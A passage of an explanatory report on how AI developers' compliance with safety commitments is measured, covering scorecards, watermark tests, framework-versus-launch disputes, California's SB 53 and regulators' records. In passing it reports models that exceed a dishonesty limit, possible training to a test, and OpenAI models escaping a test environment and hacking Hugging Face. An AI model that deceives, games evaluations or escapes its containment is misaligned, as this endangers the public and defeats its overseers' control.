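The comparison is also slightly circular. Two of the 30 indicators cover sharing information with other companies and belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and all six forum members received both points, largely because they were members. Without those two indicators, the gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 31, so most of it comes from the other indicators.

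The default points, which Wang and colleagues awarded for each indicator that did not apply to a company, have a larger effect. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, yet each received all four points for marking such content. This helped make content marking the best-performing commitment, with an average of 92%. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%. Palantir, a data-analysis company that Wang and colleagues did not regard as a frontier developer, received seven of its 14 points by default, four for marking content and three for protecting model weights.

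At least 35 of the 256 points awarded to all companies arose in this way. It is fairer to remove an inapplicable question from both the points and the maximum. Doing so for these 35 points leaves the forum's members at about 74% and lowers the other companies to about 34%. The gap grows to 40 percentage points because most of the companies with default points were outside the forum.

Palantir's three points also explain why Wang and colleagues give the result for model-weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The maximum is 48 points, from three indicators across 16 companies.

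| Company | Points for model-weight security (maximum 3) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 2 each |
| Amazon, Google | 1 each |
| Palantir | 3 by default |
| The other ten companies | 0 each |

With Palantir's default points, the total is 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. If Palantir gets zero, the total is 8 out of 48, or 16.7%, which rounds to 17%. The statement that eleven companies scored zero is also consistent only with Palantir getting zero. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 out of 45, or about 18%, which is the best figure for companies that have weights to protect.

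The 18% score for security is weak evidence that companies neglect it. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, publishing every detail of how a company protects its weights could help a thief, so even a careful company has a reason to say little. That reason doesn't apply to rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, which is better evidence that they offer no such rewards.

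### How far two readers agree

Before discussion, the two scorers gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But two people who answered at random would also agree in many cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

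Calculating p_e requires knowing how often each scorer said yes, which Wang and colleagues do not report. If both initially said yes 53% of the time, the share of yes answers in the final scores, both would say yes by chance in 0.53² = 28% of cases and no in 0.47² = 22%, so p_e would be about 0.50. Kappa would then be (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51. If both had initially said yes 70% of the time instead, kappa would be about 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 indicates moderate agreement.

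The scorers disagreed 117 times, or about seven times per company. OpenAI and Anthropic are one point apart in the final ranking, so their order could easily have been reversed. The difference between the forum's members and the other companies is about ten points per company, which is too large for a few doubtful judgements to explain.

The final scores are probably more consistent than a kappa of 0.51 suggests, because the team sharpened its criteria whenever the scorers disagreed. As far as the published record shows, no second team has independently scored the companies with the finished criteria, though one could, because Wang and colleagues released every score with its justification. Even perfect agreement would only show that two people read the documents in the same way, and both would be misled if a company had exaggerated its red-teaming.

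### Grades from an expert panel

The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, relies much more on judgement. Its Summer 2026 edition, the fourth and most recent, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collect the evidence in grading sheets. Each of seven outside experts then gives every company a letter grade in the domains within their expertise, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages these grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get its overall score.

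Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades draw on company documents, but also on safety benchmarks run by outsiders, press investigations and incident records, so a company has less control over its grade than over its score from Wang and colleagues. The drawback is that the grades cover much more than compliance. The reviewers also assessed military work and plans for controlling superhuman AI. No company got more than a D+ for those plans, and a developer could get that grade even if it kept every pledge it had signed.

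Readers also cannot tell how far the reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A measure of agreement such as kappa would be more useful here than for yes/no questions, since reviewers who can choose their own weights have more room to differ.

Letter grades can make small changes in score look large. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the institute's Winter 2025 edition. In the summer it scored 2.28, which the results table lists as a C and the accompanying text as a C+. The table appears to be right, because a C+ seems to require the full 2.3 points, just as Anthropic's 2.66 fell short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. OpenAI's apparent downgrade therefore reflects a fall of 0.03 between two editions that differed by two indicators and one new reviewer. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is far too large to dismiss on those grounds.

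#### Survey replies and the superintelligence statement

Two of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain are odd measures of safety practice. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable.

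The survey can give the public information that companies rarely publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers and what financial ties they have to outside testers. But none of the pledges in the previous section requires a company to fill in a campaign group's questionnaire. A company may refuse because it distrusts the group, is short of staff or has something to hide, and the indicator does not distinguish between these reasons.

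Endorsing the statement is harder to defend as an indicator of compliance, because it measures agreement with a policy. A developer could sign the statement and change nothing, or oppose a ban and still test its models carefully and publish the results. The institute can reasonably grade companies on whether they share its view of the danger, but a researcher measuring compliance should remove this indicator.

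Removing both indicators would probably change little at the top of the ranking. If the reviewers weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, each would account for a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.07 points. Removing both could then reverse the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87), but it could not close the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The survey can also affect grades in other domains, because the reviewers saw the answers as part of the evidence for other indicators. The five companies that replied (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai) took the top five places. That may mean that replying raises a grade, or that companies with more to show are more willing to reply. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not reply, so replying does not guarantee a good grade.

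Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. The objection has some merit for indicators such as whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by further training, but it does not excuse the lack of the safety framework Mistral promised in Seoul.

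#### Ratings of safety frameworks

One domain of the index rates the safety frameworks. It uses indicators from SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit that publishes its own ratings, but the institute's reviewers decide the grades. They assess whether a company looks systematically for risks, sets measurable thresholds, plans safeguards for when a model reaches them, and gives someone clear responsibility.

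| Company | Published framework | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba | No | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | No | F |

Documents that count equally in a simple tally can receive different grades. The reviewers praised Anthropic for its definitions, thresholds and threat modelling (its analysis of how someone could use a model to cause harm). They found that xAI's framework had some useful thresholds, but that these were in effect non-binding because the framework didn't define who had the authority to make decisions. OpenAI lost credit because its leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. Across the industry, thresholds were rarely quantitative, so outsiders could seldom tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Several companies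 also lost credit for weakening their pause pledges.

The lowest grades are harder to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework, yet they scored only a third of a letter grade below xAI, which has one. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing safety commitments. But participation in the Seoul pledge and the EU Code is also an indicator in the information-sharing domain, so the same signature can raise a company's grade twice. Any correlation between signing commitments and doing well on the index would therefore partly reflect how the institute built the index.

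### Counting disclosures

Some scorecards measure only what companies disclose, so their compilers don't have to judge conduct. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team of researchers has published since 2023. It consists of 100 questions about how developers build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. One original question was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays to people who prepare its training data.

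The 2025 edition covers 13 companies. aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score fell to 40 out of 100, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last, and describes a sharp deterioration in transparency. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. A company that disclosed exactly as much as before could therefore have lost points. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. For the same reasons, one cannot conclude much from the similarity between the 2025 average and the October 2023 average of 37 for ten developers, which *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports.

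Companies can also take part in this index. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies, including IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers wrote reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The top company had written its own report and the bottom two had not. Any advantage from taking part is less of a flaw here than in the AI Safety Index, because a company that publishes a new report has become more transparent, though its models are not necessarily safer.

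In an October 2026 report, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted safety disclosures for 857 model releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, 31 of the releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that readers could match to the specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

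SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings about named models, not general assurances. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this statement describes a policy and gives no result for any release. Any one of many kinds of finding was enough, however, so a score for toxic language counted as much as a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

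The percentage also depends heavily on what counts as a release. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis included 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not apply a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. If one company publishes a model in eight sizes and reports tests only for the largest, its disclosure rate is 12.5%. A company that publishes and tests a single model has a rate of 100%, although both did the same amount of testing. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these rates because companies name and divide their models differently. The total also includes models from 2021, when hardly anyone expected developers to publish such results. A rate for each year would show whether the pledges of 2024 made any difference.

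A more basic problem with using the count as evidence about compliance is that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities. Most of the 826 releases without a matching result therefore probably broke no Chinese disclosure rule. Developers may also have run tests without publishing the results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese research institute, has invited companies to register for safety assessments. The results of those assessments need not appear in a developer's own documents.

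The Indian Express notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety results for some major launches, but measuring the difference between the two countries would require applying the same definition to every American release.

### Why ratings of the same company differ

Only four companies appear both in the study by Wang and colleagues and in the Summer 2026 index.

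| Company | White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | AI Safety Index (evidence to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st of 16 (83.3%) | 2nd of 9 (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 2nd (80.0%) | 1st (2.66) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 3rd (76.7%) | 3rd (2.01) |
| Meta | Joint 5th (66.7%) | 4th (1.32) |

The order is the same except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. The rank correlation is 0.8, on a scale where 1 is an identical order and −1 a reversed one. But four companies can be ranked in only 24 orders, and four of those match the first ranking at least this closely, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. The 18 months between the two sets of evidence weaken the comparison further, since a company's practices may have changed.

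Ratings of corporate responsibility offer a much larger sample. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, so one agency could rate a company as responsible while another rated it as mediocre. Differences in measurement, where agencies use different indicators for the same attribute, explained 56% of the disagreement. Differences in scope, where agencies consider different attributes, explained 38%, and differences in the weights given to attributes explained 6%.

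AI scorecards differ in the same ways, including in scope. Wang and colleagues gave model-weight security three of their 30 indicators, while the Future of Life Institute left it out because companies rarely disclose enough to assess it. IBM ranked first in the Transparency Index, and Wang and colleagues gave it 6 of 7 points for public reporting but none for red-teaming, model-weight security or rewards for reporting flaws. Both results can be fair, because the Transparency Index is not designed to measure how well a company tests its models.

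Meta's results differ partly because the two scorecards measured different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company reported safety evaluations at all, and both Meta and OpenAI received the point. The institute's reviewers judged how thorough the evaluations were, and gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment and Meta a D+. A yes/no question could not have shown that difference, although the reviewers also assessed newer models.

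Weights seem to matter less, as they did among the corporate ratings. Wang and colleagues use seven indicators for public reporting and only two for rewards for outsiders, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the mean score falls from 53% to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google for third place, but OpenAI and Anthropic remain the top two and Apple stays last.

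Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company seemed to influence the scores it gave that company in separate categories. The same could happen when one expert on a panel grades a company in several domains. Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the AI Safety Index, but the published grades don't show whether it is better in all five or whether reviewers who respect its research give it the benefit of the doubt elsewhere.

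Averaging the scorecards would not solve these problems, because the scorecards share evidence and sometimes researchers. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index, and modelled the White House study partly on the Index. Klyman then took a job at Google, one of the companies covered by both. Wan, Klyman and colleagues disclose the move in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and explain that the scores were final before he started. The shared evidence is a more serious problem, because scorecards that rely on the same documents can all repeat the same mistake.

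## Checks of what developers did against what they promised

A scorecard built from documents can credit a company for a promise that it breaks. Some researchers instead compare a single promise or legal duty with an action it governs. This is easier when the action leaves a public trace, such as a generated image or a report published on launch day, than when it happens inside the company.

### Watermarks in generated images

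Anyone can check whether a company marks its AI-generated images by generating one and inspecting the file. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) did this for 50 widely used image generators. The study focused on the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark generated images in a form that software can detect, and requires whoever deploys a system to disclose deepfakes (realistic fakes of people, places or events).

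They generated at least two images with each system, usually one of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata (text attached to the file), invisible watermarks (patterns hidden in the pixels) and digital fingerprints (codes derived from the image that software can look up in a database). They also read each system's documentation and any public code.

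| Type of system | Number | Machine-readable mark | Automatic visible label on the deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App or website with access to another company's model | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App that does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 4 (8%) |

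Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images, so 14 (28% of all systems studied) marked them consistently. Another five had visible labels that users could switch off or avoid by paying, and counting these raises the share with any visible label to 18%. The 38% may be slightly too low, because the researchers could only detect watermarks that have a public detector, and their way of saving images from some systems may have removed metadata.

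These percentages are useful as a baseline. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that they are not compliance rates, because the duties were not due to begin until August 2026. The hardest number to find in Young's formula for effectiveness is what would have happened without the rule. For image marking, 38% is a rough estimate of that number, though the true baseline is lower if some companies were already preparing for the law in early 2025, as they may have been. The researchers published their detection tool, so others can repeat the test now.

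The results can also be used to check whether companies kept the White House commitment to mark AI-generated images. Five signatories had their own system in the sample (Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI), and all five marked their images, compared with 14 of the other 45 systems (31%). Wang and colleagues, using only documents, also gave high scores for content marking. But the pledge may have had little effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies have their own reasons to mark images, such as keeping them out of future training data.

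Whether images were marked also sometimes depended on which service ran the model. Stability AI marked images from its own website, but the researchers found no mark on images from two of its models on Hugging Face. Six of the 19 systems relied entirely on metadata, which social media platforms often strip when someone shares an image. A company that relies on metadata can therefore pass a test for the presence of a mark, even though the mark may be gone when someone needs it.

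### Late and missing documents

Developers' reports on new models are another kind of public evidence of compliance, and both their content and timing matter. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card, the document that describes the model's tests and limits. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on its models, but the pledge was so loosely worded that it is debatable whether the delay broke it.

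*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counts the report Google eventually published on Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most detailed of that spring. Someone checking on the day of release would have found no model card, but a scorecard compiled later could give Google full credit if it didn't record publication dates.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok (xAI in the tables above), may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency documents. This kind of allegation is easy to check because the company can refute it by pointing to the documents.

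### Safety frameworks compared with launches

It takes more interpretation to check whether a company followed a framework when it launched a model. Gallagher's essay for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three disputed launches.

| Model | Promise in the framework | What happened | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | Do not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty | xAI launched it a week after publishing the rule, with a score of 71.9% | The limit does not apply to a model for coding |
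| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Add safeguards against misaligned behaviour once a model has "high" cyber capability | OpenAI rated it "high" but acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard | The wording is ambiguous, and the safeguards are only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
| Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think update (February 2026) | Evaluate a model again after a material increase in performance | It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and Google published no new evaluation | Tests of the earlier model applied, and additional, unpublished tests confirmed that it was safe |

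The xAI case is the clearest because the limit and the result are both numbers, so anyone can compare them. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. The score alone doesn't show whether this reflects a real improvement in honesty or training aimed at the test.

The evidence against Google is weaker. Deep Think is a mode that uses more computation on each answer, so some of the jump in its score may not come from a more capable underlying model. Gallagher suspects the update ran on a new model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card a week later. If so, users had access to a new frontier model for seven days before Google published a model card for it. But Gallagher is inferring this from the timing, and a higher score on abstract puzzles doesn't necessarily mean a model has become more dangerous.

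The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about how to read one passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary safety policy. OpenAI admitted to Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the Midas Project had misread it. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the original wording was clear. OpenAI also said the safeguards were unnecessary because the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. But according to Gallagher, OpenAI also says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability.

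A company in this position writes the rule, interprets it and decides whether its own model has triggered it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But comparing a framework with a launch can miss a breach if the company wrongly concludes that its model is below the threshold.

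### The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53

SB 53 gives such disputes legal weight by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that the Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of at least three violations that year. The accusation concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet the law.

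According to Nolan and Forlini, the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The tiers did not appear in any of the three system cards, and none of the cards had a section on any of the four risks. Omitting the tiers would be a straightforward breach if OpenAI had bound itself to publish one for every model.

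The wording in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser than that.

| Risk | Tiers | Description of the highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1–3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1–3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
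| Loss of control | 1–3, mostly "exploratory" | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It says it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but does not say that those details include a tier. OpenAI has no tier for harmful manipulation because it considers its approach too exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

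The missing tiers alone are therefore weak evidence of a breach. OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them, or judged that doing so was not practicable. Its system cards assess the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. Astra, for example, received that framework's top cyber rating, "critical".

The Midas Project has a stronger case on loss of control. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk and publishes details of its assessments at launch. The Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so a system card organised around that framework could easily leave the subject out.

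OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or circumventing controls. A court could regard such results as the promised details. But they compare Astra with another model rather than placing it on a fixed scale, as a tier would, and a model can be safer than its predecessor and still pose an unacceptable risk.

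OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said, much as it had when it published the Frontier Governance Framework, that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI complied, because OpenAI designated the newer document as the one that California's law requires.

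No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation by mid-November 2026. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over a July attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court could decide those claims without considering whether OpenAI had to publish risk tiers.

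### How a duty to follow one's own text can reward vagueness

The Midas Project could make its case from public documents because SB 53 holds a company to its own published framework. Before the law, a company that departed from its framework could answer that the framework was voluntary. Now a critic can compare the framework with a system card and allege a violation that carries a fine of up to $1 million.

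The same rule makes precise promises riskier. If xAI's 50% limit had been legally binding when the company launched Grok Code Fast 1, xAI would have published both the limit and the evidence that it had broken that limit. A company that promises to act "where appropriate and practicable" can defend almost any decision. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan and Forlini that it is "totally up to" companies to choose the rules.

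Gallagher thinks companies are already responding to this incentive. She calls Anthropic's legal compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy and says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. She expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework. OpenAI also has one document for regulators and another that it calls the foundation of its approach.

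A developer may also have an honest reason for vague wording. OpenAI may hedge about loss of control because nobody yet knows how to measure it well, and a precise but badly chosen threshold could do harm. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as a defender of the law's approach, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers should probably not write technical rules, but would have them written by an independent expert body, as the United States does with accounting standards, rather than by the companies.

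Companies with the most specific promises give critics the most to check, so they may face more alleged violations than companies with vaguer promises and worse conduct. A count of violations should therefore also record how many of each company's promises are specific enough for an outsider to test.

### Company responses to outside findings

An observer can also check how a company responded when an outside evaluator found a problem. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, Belfer Center, 18 November 2026) looked for public evidence of such responses.

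| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 reports |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 findings |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86.0%) |

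The researchers counted findings instead of reports because reports contained about 2.5 findings on average, and a company may act on only some of the findings in a report.

To count as adverse, a finding had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer. This excluded theoretical worries, as well as results about unnamed models, for which nobody could hold a particular company responsible. The finding also had to point to a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own public frameworks, which makes it harder for the industry to claim it never considered the problem dangerous. This stage eliminated more than four in five findings.

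The last filter removed another 32 findings that did not meet the criteria for significant risk. Casper and colleagues set these criteria in advance. Otherwise they could have decided which findings were serious after seeing which ones companies had answered, and shifted the result in either direction.

The Belfer study counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. For example, researchers might discover a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. If the company blocked the prompt in its next update but announced only that it had "improved safety", the study would count this as no response, even though the company had fixed the problem.

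That strict rule is justified because an outsider can't tell a silent fix from an unrelated improvement, or from a filter that blocks only the exact prompt in the report. Without attribution, there is also no way to know whether the outside evaluation made any difference.

The 86% is therefore the share of serious findings with no visible response, and the share of hazards left unfixed may be much lower. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, for example, only 77 of the 179 (43%) would have had no response. Companies sometimes have a reason to keep quiet, because explaining how they blocked an attack can help people get around the block. Some findings were also recent, and companies had at most about three months to respond to those from August 2026 before the study came out. On the other hand, some of the 25 documented responses may not have worked.

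Developers have made no general pledge to answer every outside finding in public, so the 86% figure is not a rate of broken promises. Casper and colleagues recommend formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as drugs, transport and finance. If a law required a public response within a set period, the same count would measure compliance.

Governments did little to make up for the missing responses. Casper and colleagues documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

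The sample also depends on which models outsiders can examine. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that outside evaluation usually happens when a developer opts in or pays for it, so the developer controls the terms. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, and that developers funded some of the outside organisations that evaluated their models. A company that gives outsiders more access will probably face more adverse findings, so ranking companies by their number of unanswered findings could penalise the more open ones.

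### What stays inside the company

These checks can contradict a company's account of itself, which a document-based scorecard can't do. Someone who read only xAI's framework might give the company credit for setting a measurable limit on lying, but xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model exceeded that limit. The checks depend on public evidence, though, and critics could see Grok's score but not the results of Google's additional tests of Deep Think.

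Launch documents may not cover the conduct that matters most. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which reveals little about risks from developers' internal systems and practices. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, so even a perfect comparison of the company's system cards with its frameworks could have missed the weaknesses that allowed it.

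Even a state government can struggle to get details of incidents from a developer. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena for information about cybersecurity incidents at the company. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The state says in its complaint that it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

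No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Even with those reports, an outsider would need the records of each incident to determine which of the 80 incidents, if any, broke a promise in OpenAI's frameworks.

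## Regulators' records and disputes with regulators

A regulator can demand documents that outsiders never see, so its files can be useful evidence of who complies. But fewer recorded cases and disputes do not necessarily mean that companies are behaving better. The number of cases also depends on how hard the regulator looks, and a company can get on well with a regulator for reasons that have little to do with compliance.

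### Recorded and actual violations

A violation enters the record only if someone detects it. On average, therefore,

R = V × p

where R is the number of recorded violations, V is the number of actual violations and p is the chance of detecting any one of them. Suppose that 40 out of 100 firms break a rule and the regulator catches 10% of them, so it records 4 cases. It then hires more inspectors. The number of violators falls to 20, detection rises to 40%, and the regulator records 8 cases. Recorded cases have doubled although violations have halved. The new inspectors may well have caused both changes, since firms that expect an inspection have more reason to obey. Cutting the inspection budget could do the reverse, and the record would improve as conduct got worse.

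A trend in recorded cases therefore shows the trend in violations only if detection stays constant or can be measured. Jonathan Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) proposed a statistical remedy that estimates two equations together. One gives the chance that a firm breaks the rule, based on features such as its size. The other gives the chance that an inspector notices a violation, based on factors such as the inspector's experience and time on site. A firm with a clean file may have obeyed the rule or escaped detection, and the method estimates how likely each explanation is.

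To separate the two equations, a researcher needs a factor that affects whether violations are detected but not whether firms commit them. Suppose a regulator randomly assigns two inspectors to similar factories, and one records violations at 12% of them and the other at 6%. Because the factories are alike, the second inspector is probably missing about half of what the first would find. But the first may be missing violations too. To estimate how many, the researcher needs either further statistical assumptions or a sample of firms inspected so thoroughly that almost no violations were missed.

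Detection-controlled estimation requires a record of every inspection, including those that found nothing, with details of the inspector and the firm. It usually takes hundreds of cases. There are only a few frontier developers, and no AI regulator has published such a record. A cruder method is for someone else to repeat the regulator's checks and compare the results, as state auditors did in New York.

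### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, regulates employers that use software to score or screen job applicants rather than frontier developers. It is unusually useful for studying regulators' records because researchers, city officials and state auditors have all examined compliance with it. Each year an employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias by race and sex, and must post a summary of the results online. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

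For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The share of employers that broke the law may be lower than 95%, because the law covers software only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this if its output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give its output. Each employer decides for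 itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' follow-up emails said it did not.

Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is not required to post one. Even an observer who checked every website without error could not count the violations or calculate what share of the employers required to post an audit had complied.

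The audits that employers did post may not be representative either. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

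An employer with bad audit results has a reason not to post them. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, but a low one could help someone sue for discrimination, so lawyers may consider it safer to break the posting rule than to publish the evidence. The employers that post audits may therefore be those with better results. This doesn't prove that any employer hid a bad audit, although one did take down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search.

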